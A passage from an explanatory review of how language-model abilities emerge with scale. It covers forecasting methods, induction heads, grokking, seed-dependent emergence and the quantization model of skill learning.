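Truncation and masking need no teacher, so the researchers could test them more widely, on Delphi and four families of finished models from Alibaba and Google. They averaged the two methods' forecasts on GSM8K, AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard sigmoid, and the hinted forecast of the largest model was closer in 17 of 19 comparisons. For the Qwen2.5 model that scored 12%, the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. On Delphi, however, when the target was more than ten times larger,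 masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation alone gave forecasts that were much too high. Their average did well partly because these errors canceled out, which may not happen elsewhere.

All of these tests used models that already existed. The researchers kept the larger models out of each forecast, but they had seen how accuracy changed across whole families before they chose the formula. Delphi is the only one of the five families built as a series with a single recipe, and it has just one model at 10²³ FLOPs.

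A more basic limit is that the method needs worked solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, these came from much stronger models, and the researchers kept only exam questions that those models could solve. Logit mixing also needs a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the model being tested. With teachers from the Qwen2.5 family, the method partly failed. At some hint levels, the smallest models scored higher than the larger ones because their token probabilities were more even, so the teacher determined the output more often.

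Models can also be compared by how well they predict a solution they are given, without having to write one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each token of expert solutions. A combination of several such measures, with extra weight on particular kinds of token, ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning tests with an average correlation of 0.81 to their true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Using expert solutions was not enough by itself, since an earlier method that used a weighted loss on them reached only 0.33. One of the new measures reached 0.54 on its own, so much of the gain came from combining several.

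### Earlier ways around the floor

Researchers had tried to get past the floor since 2023, and the simplest idea was to look harder for rare successes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let models attempt each problem until they succeeded, up to 100,000 times. If a model needs K attempts to succeed once, its estimated success rate is 1/K, so the method can detect rates around one in 100,000. Their formula for a model with N parameters is

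success rate ≈ e^(−k·N^(−α))

This is the exact-match effect again, with errors per token that shrink as a power law. The quantity log(−log(success rate)) falls linearly with log N, so a forecaster can extend the line.

The researchers fitted the method to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The best of their four forecasts was 5.987%, and the result was 5.990%. On a task of guessing films from emoji, the forecast was 0.31% and the result was 0.26%, an error of about a fifth. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber rare real successes.

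Snell and colleagues instead used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. They worked with saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored at or near chance on four benchmarks. Fine-tuned copies began to do better than chance at a higher loss, so earlier in training, and more examples moved the starting point earlier still. With D examples, the loss at which scores begin to climb was about

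E(D) = k·(log D)^α + m

where k, α and m are fitted numbers. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. On all four benchmarks, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which larger models began to improve.

An error of 0.1 nats matters a great deal to somebody planning a training run, as the method's forecast for APPS shows. APPS is a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to climb when the loss was 0.15 nats lower. They estimated that this would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, which is more than four times as large. They could not check the forecast because they did not have a larger LLaMA 2 model.

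Another approach was to predict one benchmark from others. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests. Three combinations of these scores captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, a sort of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Within each family, this general score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

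Ruan and colleagues used the combined scores to forecast four BIG-bench tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities. With so many models, the jumps turned out to be smooth S-curves, and the weaker models' scores predicted those of the stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well. This is better evidence than a test on old models, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the results.

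Still, some of the weaker models scored slightly above chance, and the method uses those scores to anchor the curve. It also requires the new model's scores on other tests. The researchers predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from weaker models' agent scores and GPT-4's own results on simpler benchmarks. A developer could use this method to skip an expensive test of a finished model, but to forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet, they would first have to forecast its general ability.

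### Tasks that don't follow a simple formula

These successes come from a limited set of tasks, and a wider survey was less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy followed a simple formula based on loss in 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

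The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on one collection of data seemed to learn a question-answering task faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes another study in which loss tracked ability across different model designs as long as the training data stayed the same. The difference in training data may therefore explain the reversal, but it doesn't explain the irregular tasks, because Lourie and colleagues found most tasks irregular even with the data held fixed.

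Some of the irregularity comes from how people run the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in another that offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a project whose models were too similar, but a clearer one in a project with a wider range of models. The 39% therefore reflects current practice with one kind of formula. Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques might raise it.

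The three of them then helped to build a forecaster that assumes no formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes this forecaster, a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes in the first 20% of a new run, including the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for standard S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss. It also worked on tasks and types of model not in its training data. About 90% of the improvement came from using the history of scores without a fixed formula, and the rest from the token probabilities.

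A low average error is easier to achieve when scores barely change. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training data missed by only 3.9 points, and the new forecaster missed by 2.0. An average over 66 tasks can also hide large errors on the few whose scores suddenly rise. All the tasks were classification tasks, in which a model picks from given answers, so the study does not cover the written solutions that GSM8K requires.

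The 2023 study of repeated attempts found a different obstacle. On five of eight tasks that required models to follow deliberately odd patterns, success grew faster than the straight line predicted, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The study also proved that a chain of reasoning steps can't cause such acceleration if each step follows the paper's formula, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then slows progress on the whole chain.

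The researchers suggested that a model might contain two ways of solving the task, one that works early but improves slowly and another that starts badly but improves fast. The success rate would follow the first until the second overtook it. A forecaster who had only seen data from before that point could fit it perfectly and still miss the faster improvement that followed. The idea fitted the curves well, but they did not look inside the networks to check it.

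### How far ahead forecasts have worked

The methods differ greatly in how far they have extrapolated. The table gives the ratio of the target model's compute to that of the largest model used for the forecast.

| Method | Compute ratio | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hints from a teacher | 1,000 | GSM8K |
| Fine-tuning | about 4 | MMLU, GSM8K |
| Fine-tuning | about 2 | CommonsenseQA, judging whether sentences are grammatical |
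| Repeated attempts | about 2.6 | Programming, dates, films from emoji |
| Neural forecaster | 5, within one training run | 66 classification tasks |

Patel and colleagues' measures forecast performance at up to 18 times the scale, with about half the error of other methods. The thousandfold forecast stands out, but it covers only one model on one benchmark of grade-school problems. Snell and colleagues credit OpenAI with forecasting some of GPT-4's abilities a thousandfold ahead in 2023, but on tasks where the smaller models already scored above zero.

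All these forecasts also assume that developers keep working in much the same way. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of public post-trained models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only the best 2% of models exceed, then checked whether about 98% of newer models still scored below that limit. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within about two percentage points of that target. On competition math, the limit kept rising, and among the newest releases it rose mainly for models with the most compute. A forecast of that limit from earlier models would have been too low. Even the stable limits were tested only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used.

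None of these studies forecasts, from models that always fail, how much compute an agent will need to complete a long task. Measuring a very low success rate through repeated attempts would be very expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a British government test of hacking skills costs $3,000 to $5,000, so detecting a success rate of one in a thousand would take at least $3 million. It might be cheaper to give the agent a hint by starting it partway through a successful run. Other researchers have already used this method to rank models that almost never succeed on their own, but a ranking doesn't predict when a model will be able to complete the task.

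Success is harder to predict on tasks that nobody has done, because there is no worked solution to reveal or successful run to replay. A forecaster could still use scores on related tasks, as Ruan and colleagues did, but would have to guess how those scores translate into success on the new task.

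## Do abilities switch on suddenly inside a network?

The study of repeated attempts did not settle whether a model can contain two competing ways of solving a task. Other researchers have looked inside networks, mostly small ones, by saving copies during training and comparing how the parts work before and after an ability appears. In the best-studied cases, the ability appears within a short stretch of training, but some of what it depends on is present beforehand.

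### What an attention head does

Most large language models are transformers, networks whose stacked layers each process every token of a text. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It then takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. The table of weights, S, is the head's *attention pattern*. If V is the stored information, the head's output is S × V.

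Early in training, an attention head often spreads its weight almost evenly over the tokens so far, so its output is roughly an average of their information. With further training, one head may put nearly all its weight on the token just before the current one, and another may link adjectives to the nouns they describe.

### Copying from earlier in the text

An *induction head* continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If a story has mentioned the Dursleys and now reaches "The Durs", the head attends mostly to the "leys" that followed the earlier "Durs", which makes "leys" a more likely continuation. This takes two heads in different layers. One records at each token which token came before it, and the other searches those records for the current token. Neither head helps much without the other, which may partly explain why the ability appears suddenly.

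Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model benefits from more preceding text, by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with at least two layers, the benefit was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it was about 0.4 nats, and it hardly changed after that. Induction heads formed while the benefit was rising.

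For the large models, this change came 1–2% of the way through training. The small models trained on only about 10 billion tokens, and the change lasted for about a fifth of their training. It was large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss, where most single abilities would be far too small to see. The models also got worse at some predictions. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", they gave a lower probability to the first "Mrs Potter", as one would expect if they had started to copy.

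Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. A head finds tokens by their *keys*, which are like labels. The modified networks mixed each token's key k with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = m·k(j) + (1 − m)·k(j−1)

Training sets the value of m, which lies between 0 and 1. A single head can now check what came before a token without help from another layer. One-layer models normally never develop much in-context learning, but they did with this change, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

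The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved copies of each model and did not remove any heads from these models. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may form at the same time and contribute to the effect.

Before the change, the models already used nearby text, and their predictions kept improving up to about the 50th token of a passage. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers that had to label an item using examples in the prompt. Before their sudden improvement, they had learned to choose at random between the two labels in the prompt instead of among all five possible labels. First-layer heads contributed directly to the answers at that stage, but by the end of training, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

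But such earlier progress may not be necessary. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses just 19 numbers to describe the training of a simplified transformer. Three of these numbers together make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head still formed, and slightly sooner.

### Memorizing first and generalizing later

In *grokking*, a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorized its training examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a one-layer transformer during grokking. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it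 did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data (*epochs*), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. A possible answer c then gets the score

cos(w·(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the number just above it gets about −2. Without these frequencies, the network did no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

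Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general method improves. *Excluded loss* is the network's loss on the training pairs when it can't use those frequencies, and it rises as the network relies less on memory.

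| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing the examples | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Building the general method | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clearing out the memorized answers | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network spent about 8,000 epochs building the general method while its results on new pairs barely changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized solution acts as noise that hides the general one. Training includes *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the network's parameters. The general method needs smaller parameters than memorization does, so weight decay favors it and eventually removes the memorized answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

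This is a mechanism threshold, but the network didn't switch methods at a single moment. The visible jump came when the old method faded, long after the new one had started to form.

Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Grokking also depends on repeating a small set of examples. When the researchers supplied enough data, the delay disappeared, although the losses on training and unseen pairs still dropped sharply at the same time. The language models in the induction-head study never saw the same text twice, so a long hidden phase like this one may be less common in ordinary pretraining.

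### How BERT learned grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations. When the hidden word is "nests", for example, one head may connect it to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly".

In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The grammatical attention patterns appeared first, in a brief spike, then leveled off while the loss kept falling. Soon afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, a test in which it must prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. Both changes also appeared with continuous scores, so a harsh scoring rule can't explain them.

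To date each change, the researchers looked for the step t at which a measure f speeds up most, which is where

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, with Δ as a fixed number of steps. Every curve has such a point, even a gentle one. The formula therefore tells us when a change happened but not whether it was sudden. The evidence for suddenness is the steepness of the curves themselves.

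The team then tested whether the grammar scores depended on the attention patterns, by adding a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention to grammatical neighbors)

A positive λ discourages the patterns and a negative one encourages them. After 100,000 steps, models trained with a positive λ throughout scored 67% on BLiMP, while ordinary models scored 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the models with a positive λ had still learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. Encouraging the patterns left the BLiMP score at 74% but made the model much worse at predicting words, with a loss of 2.39 instead of 1.77.

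Penalizing the patterns for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, to 1.75, though the advantage faded with longer training. When the penalty lasted longer, the models learned a different strategy at around 6,000 steps. Lifting the penalty after that did not produce the usual spike in grammatical attention. An early change can therefore prevent a later one, and which comes first may depend on chance.

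### Finding the moment an ability appears

Chen and colleagues used three random seeds for each setting, and the induction-head study had one run per model, which is too few to show how much the timing depends on luck. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten runs with different seeds. Each run had 154 saved copies of the model, taken at the start of training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

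The researchers gave the models single prompts from four tasks. In one, the prompt contained a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. The other three tasks were completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out that John gave something to Mary and not to himself.

An ability counted as present if the right token was the model's most likely next token. If the final copy had the ability, the researchers tested a copy from the middle of training, then one from the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The method works only if models keep an ability once they gain it, and the researchers found that they did. They placed the *point of emergence* halfway between the first copy that had the ability and the copy before it.

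Models of the same size gained the same ability at very different times. Larger models gained it earlier on average, and more of them gained it at all. On the repeated numbers, some of the smaller models still failed at the end of training, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters succeeded.

Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. But after the first thousand steps, the copies are about 2 billion tokens apart, so the apparent jump could be a gradual rise that lasted almost as long as the period in which induction heads formed in the 2022 study.

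The researchers then tried to bring out the ability before it had appeared by itself, using a method called *patching*.

1. They ran the prompt through the first copy that had the ability and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the copy before it, but replaced one head's pattern with the later one. The head's output changed from S × V to S′ × V, and everything else in the network stayed as it was.
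3. They noted how much the probability of the right token rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They took the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced all their patterns together.

Patching let the earlier copy do the task and closed most of the gap between the two copies. No single head was enough. For the repeated numbers, the model needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that copied, much like the two parts of an induction head. The earlier copy already stored the right information and could turn it into an answer, but its heads were not yet attending to the right positions.

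Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. Selection is less likely to be the only explanation, though, because in the 410-million-parameter models, the lists of top heads for different prompts of the same task overlapped nearly five times as much as random lists would. But the models did not learn all these prompts at the same time, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result on any one of them.

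To find out why good attention patterns are slow to appear, the researchers invented a puzzle with a known solution. The input is 16 random zeros and ones. Each output bit indicates whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even, and the network has to learn which three. Finding two of them doesn't help, because the third can still make the count odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the heads began attending to the right inputs for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the right pattern, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 input bits, networks without this help failed to learn most versions of the puzzle within 10,000 steps.

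Networks with more heads learned faster, perhaps because each head searches separately. If each head had a 5% chance (an invented number) of finding the pattern in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32. The chance rises gradually as the network grows, even though each discovery is abrupt. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also uses a lottery analogy to explain how networks acquire the frequencies they use for clock arithmetic. But extra size doesn't always help. On the 16-bit puzzle, networks with more layers did worse.

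### When some runs succeed and others fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many more copies of much smaller networks. One set learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and was then tested on 40-digit numbers. The team trained 200 networks of each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups, one near zero and one high. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose mostly gradually.

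This can look like a jump. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every successful run scores 80% and every other run scores zero.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score of all runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 4 (largest) | 80% | 64% | 80% |

The average score rises by the same amount with each increase in size. But a developer who trains one model of each size is most likely to see scores of 0, 0, 80% and 80%, and may conclude that the ability requires the third size. Another developer using different seeds could see the jump earlier or later. There is a 16% chance that the second size will succeed and the third will fail.

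Scores from a series of single runs can also rise smoothly, if all the runs fall in the same group and that group's scores improve with size. On a counting task with 250 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. They picked these as the most extreme cases, so the pair doesn't show how often either pattern occurs. Using the same seed at every size doesn't make the runs comparable, because the seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes.

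The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so the scoring rule alone doesn't explain the split. Scale gradually changes the probability that a run acquires the ability, but each run either acquires it or doesn't.

But the probability doesn't rise gradually from the very smallest models. On the counting task, no one-layer network, however wide, could count much beyond the lengths it had trained on. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers. Both tasks require a minimum network size, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone who saw only one run of each size would probably overestimate that minimum.

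As networks for the counting task became wider, their average score fell before it rose again. The successful runs kept getting better, but for a while there were fewer of them.

In a test of English grammar, networks had to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, but a network can also learn the wrong rule of moving whichever auxiliary verb comes first. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. Six-layer networks were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they applied the wrong rule every time.

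Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and randomized the last attention layer and the output layer. They then retrained the models on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split between scores near zero and scores of 25% or more, while the larger model's runs all scored around 25% or higher. Random guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores near zero isn't answering in the required format. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned to answer multiple-choice questions, and is weaker evidence of what it knew.

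### How much small models reveal about the largest ones

Induction heads are the best evidence that such changes carry over to bigger models. The same bump appeared in models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters, and the models benefited about equally from extra text afterwards. The other findings come from much narrower tests. The Pythia models had under a billion parameters and did elementary tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to harder abilities. None of these experiments covers the post-training that gives current systems many of their skills.

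Timing may also vary less than the Pythia results suggest. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study comparing training runs with different seeds, which found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed a lot. The two results may be compatible, because a benchmark averages over many questions, so differences between single prompts can cancel out.

Since larger models acquired elementary abilities more reliably, the largest ones are unlikely to miss them by bad luck. Chance would matter more for abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn. In the most advanced models, these would be the newest abilities. Developers rarely train such a model more than once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary. If they vary as they did in the small networks, one failed run does not prove that a model is too small, and two developers could train models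 the same way and get different abilities.

A forecast would then need both the chance that a run succeeds and its score if it does. If a run has a 70% chance of scoring 80% and otherwise scores zero, the average is 56%, a score that no single run would get.

Looking inside a network during training might give some warning of a new ability. BERT's attention patterns changed before its grammar scores did, and the general method for clock arithmetic formed long before the test results improved. But as Barez and colleagues point out, nearly all such evidence is retrospective. The researchers already knew which ability had appeared and searched saved copies of the network for its beginnings. A developer watching a new model would have to recognize the beginnings of an ability without knowing what it will be.

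## How can many small jumps add up to a smooth curve, and when do they not?

A network can gain an ability within a short stretch of training while its overall loss falls smoothly. This can happen if the model learns a great many separate skills, each with only a small effect on the average loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a formula in which jumps alone produce an ordinary scaling law.

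### Learning skills in order of usefulness

The quantization model treats what a network learns as a list of indivisible skills, or *quanta*, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. It makes three assumptions.

1. A model has either learned a skill completely or not at all, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
2. Models learn the most useful skills first, so more scale takes a model further down the same list.
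3. The frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law.

If skill 1 is the most common, the share of tokens that need skill k is

p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / Z

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the skills become rarer, and Z is whatever makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token needs exactly one skill. The loss on that token is B if the model lacks the skill and A if it has it. After the first n skills, only the tokens that need a later skill still cost extra, so

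L(n) = A + (B − A) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve p from n onwards, which is n^(−α) / (α·Z). Therefore

L(n) ≈ A + constant × n^(−α)

This is a power law plus a floor, the usual form of a scaling law. For a simple example, suppose α is 1 (so Z is about 1.645), A is zero and B is 1 nat.

| Skills learned | Remaining loss (nats) | Drop from the next skill (nats) | Drop as a share of the remaining loss |
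|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.152 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.005 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0000006 | 0.1% |

With ten times as many skills, the loss falls to roughly a tenth. The early steps are large, but by the hundredth skill each step is too small to see on a graph. But on the tokens that require skill 101, the loss stays at 1 nat while the model learns the first 100 skills, and then drops to zero. In language models, α seems to be closer to 0.08 than to 1, so ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the loss above the floor.

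The model also predicts where each threshold lies. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, learning skill 1,000 requires a network ten times as large as learning skill 100, and the loss above the floor falls as the number of parameters to the power −α. If a network learns a skill only after training on τ examples that use it, skill k appears when the training set reaches about τ / p(k) examples. For example, if one training example in a million uses a skill and the network needs a thousand such examples, the threshold is a billion examples. A forecaster would therefore need to know how often the training examples use the skill.

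*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the limits from model size and data into one law. Training on the same text again adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

### The evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on 500 odd-or-even puzzles like those of Baherwani and colleagues, each using its own three bits out of 100. They made some puzzles more common than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. The average loss fell roughly as a power law with network size, training time and data, while the loss on each individual puzzle stayed flat and then dropped.

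The theory gives an exponent of 0.29 for training time, but the measured exponent was about 0.45 because rare puzzles took less extra time than expected. The researchers also designed the data to satisfy their third assumption, so the experiment shows that small jumps can produce a scaling law, but not whether they do so in language.

For that, they used the Pythia language models and tracked the loss on individual tokens as the models grew. The loss dropped at one size on a few tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. The researchers can explain the gradual improvement by supposing that most tokens draw on many skills, but the theory can then fit either a sharp or a gradual curve, which makes it harder to refute. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be luck.

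In their most direct attempt to find the skills, the team compared the gradients for different tokens. The gradient for a token shows how small changes to each parameter would affect the loss on it. If a network predicts two tokens with the same internal parts, their gradients should be similar, so the team sorted 10,000 tokens into groups with similar gradients. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

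This agreement is weak evidence. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 corresponds to an α between 0.04 and 0.44, so ten times as many skills could remove between 9% and 64% of the remaining loss. On the puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The researchers also used only tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted confidently, so the groups can't include skills that only larger models have.

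A power law in the loss doesn't settle the matter either, because other assumptions also lead to one. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a network must cross barriers to gain new abilities. If high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law without any assumption about how often each skill is needed in text. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper's own "Domino" model predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps, which seems closer to published results.

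Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing itself. They trained a network on 64 odd-or-even puzzles of equal complexity. The fall in the total loss was 22.6 times as drawn out as the fall on a typical puzzle. They also changed the second assumption. In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to

difficulty, given what the network already knows / how often the data call for the skill

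so learning one skill can bring another closer. When simple puzzles and the harder ones built on them were about equally common, networks learned the simple ones first. When the harder ones were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, by a direct route. The order of the thresholds therefore depends on the mixture of data as well as on the skills. Nobody has yet tested this version on large language models.

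If the account is roughly right, it explains why a quantitative description can be adequate for the total loss but not for a single task. Learning one rare skill hardly changes the average loss. The smoothing also requires that no single skill affects the loss as much as induction heads do.

### When a task needs several skills

So far, each task has depended on one skill. If a task needs skills 5, 40 and 900, a model that learns them in order can't do it until it has learned skill 900. The rarest skill sets the threshold, and the model may learn most of the required skills long before its score improves.

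Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed this in a small image generator. Its pictures varied in shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The researchers trained it on four of the eight combinations and asked it for the other four. After about 20 passes through the data, it could draw the combinations that differed from a training example in only one attribute. At around 40 passes, it suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two attributes. It had learned shape and size early but kept drawing in red, the more common color in its training data.

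The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that it had the right shape, color and size. In an invented example, if these are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, their product is 0.09 and their average is 0.67. When the probability of the right color rises to 0.95, the product jumps to 0.86. Exact match multiplies probabilities in the same way, but for tokens instead of attributes. Okawa and colleagues consider the smooth rise of the average deceptive, since a red triangle is of little use to someone who asked for a blue one.

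Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for tasks that need n abilities. If a model has a probability p of picking up each ability at every training step, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

This assumes that the abilities arrive independently and that the model never loses one. The table shows about how many steps it takes when p is 1%.

| Abilities needed | 10% chance of having them all | 50% chance | 90% chance |
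|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps | 69 steps | 229 steps |
| 10 | 157 steps | 269 steps | 454 steps |
| 100 | 376 steps | 495 steps | 682 steps |

Each tenfold increase in the number of abilities delays the halfway point by only about 200 steps, because the model learns them all in parallel. The curve for 100 abilities takes longer to climb from 10% to 90% than the curve for one (306 steps compared with 219), but it looks more sudden because it stays flat for hundreds of steps first.

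The formula is much simpler than the experiment, where some abilities were easier to learn than others. The researchers compare their small generator to a laboratory mouse, useful for finding hypotheses to test on larger systems. They found a similar order of learning when they repeated the work with photographs of faces, with one exception that they attribute to an imbalance between women and men in the data.

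However, a model can sometimes improve on a task before it has learned every skill the task requires. Minniti and colleagues built puzzles from two odd-or-even tests, each giving 0 or 1, where the answer was 0 if both tests gave 1 and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned one test knows the answer whenever that test gives 0, which is half the time, and otherwise has to guess. On one such puzzle, the loss paused at half its starting value, then fell again when the network learned the other test. Whether a score stays flat until the model learns the last skill therefore depends on how the task combines its parts.

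### How quickly combinations follow single skills

The number of skill combinations grows so fast that no training set could contain them all. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order, but a large training set might have 10¹³ tokens. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask how a model could nevertheless become good at most of these combinations.

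They picture language as a network that links each piece of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councilmen and demonstrations. A model that assigns equal probability to the two groups has a loss of 0.69 nats on the question "Who feared violence?" All of that loss is avoidable, because a human reader is certain of the answer.

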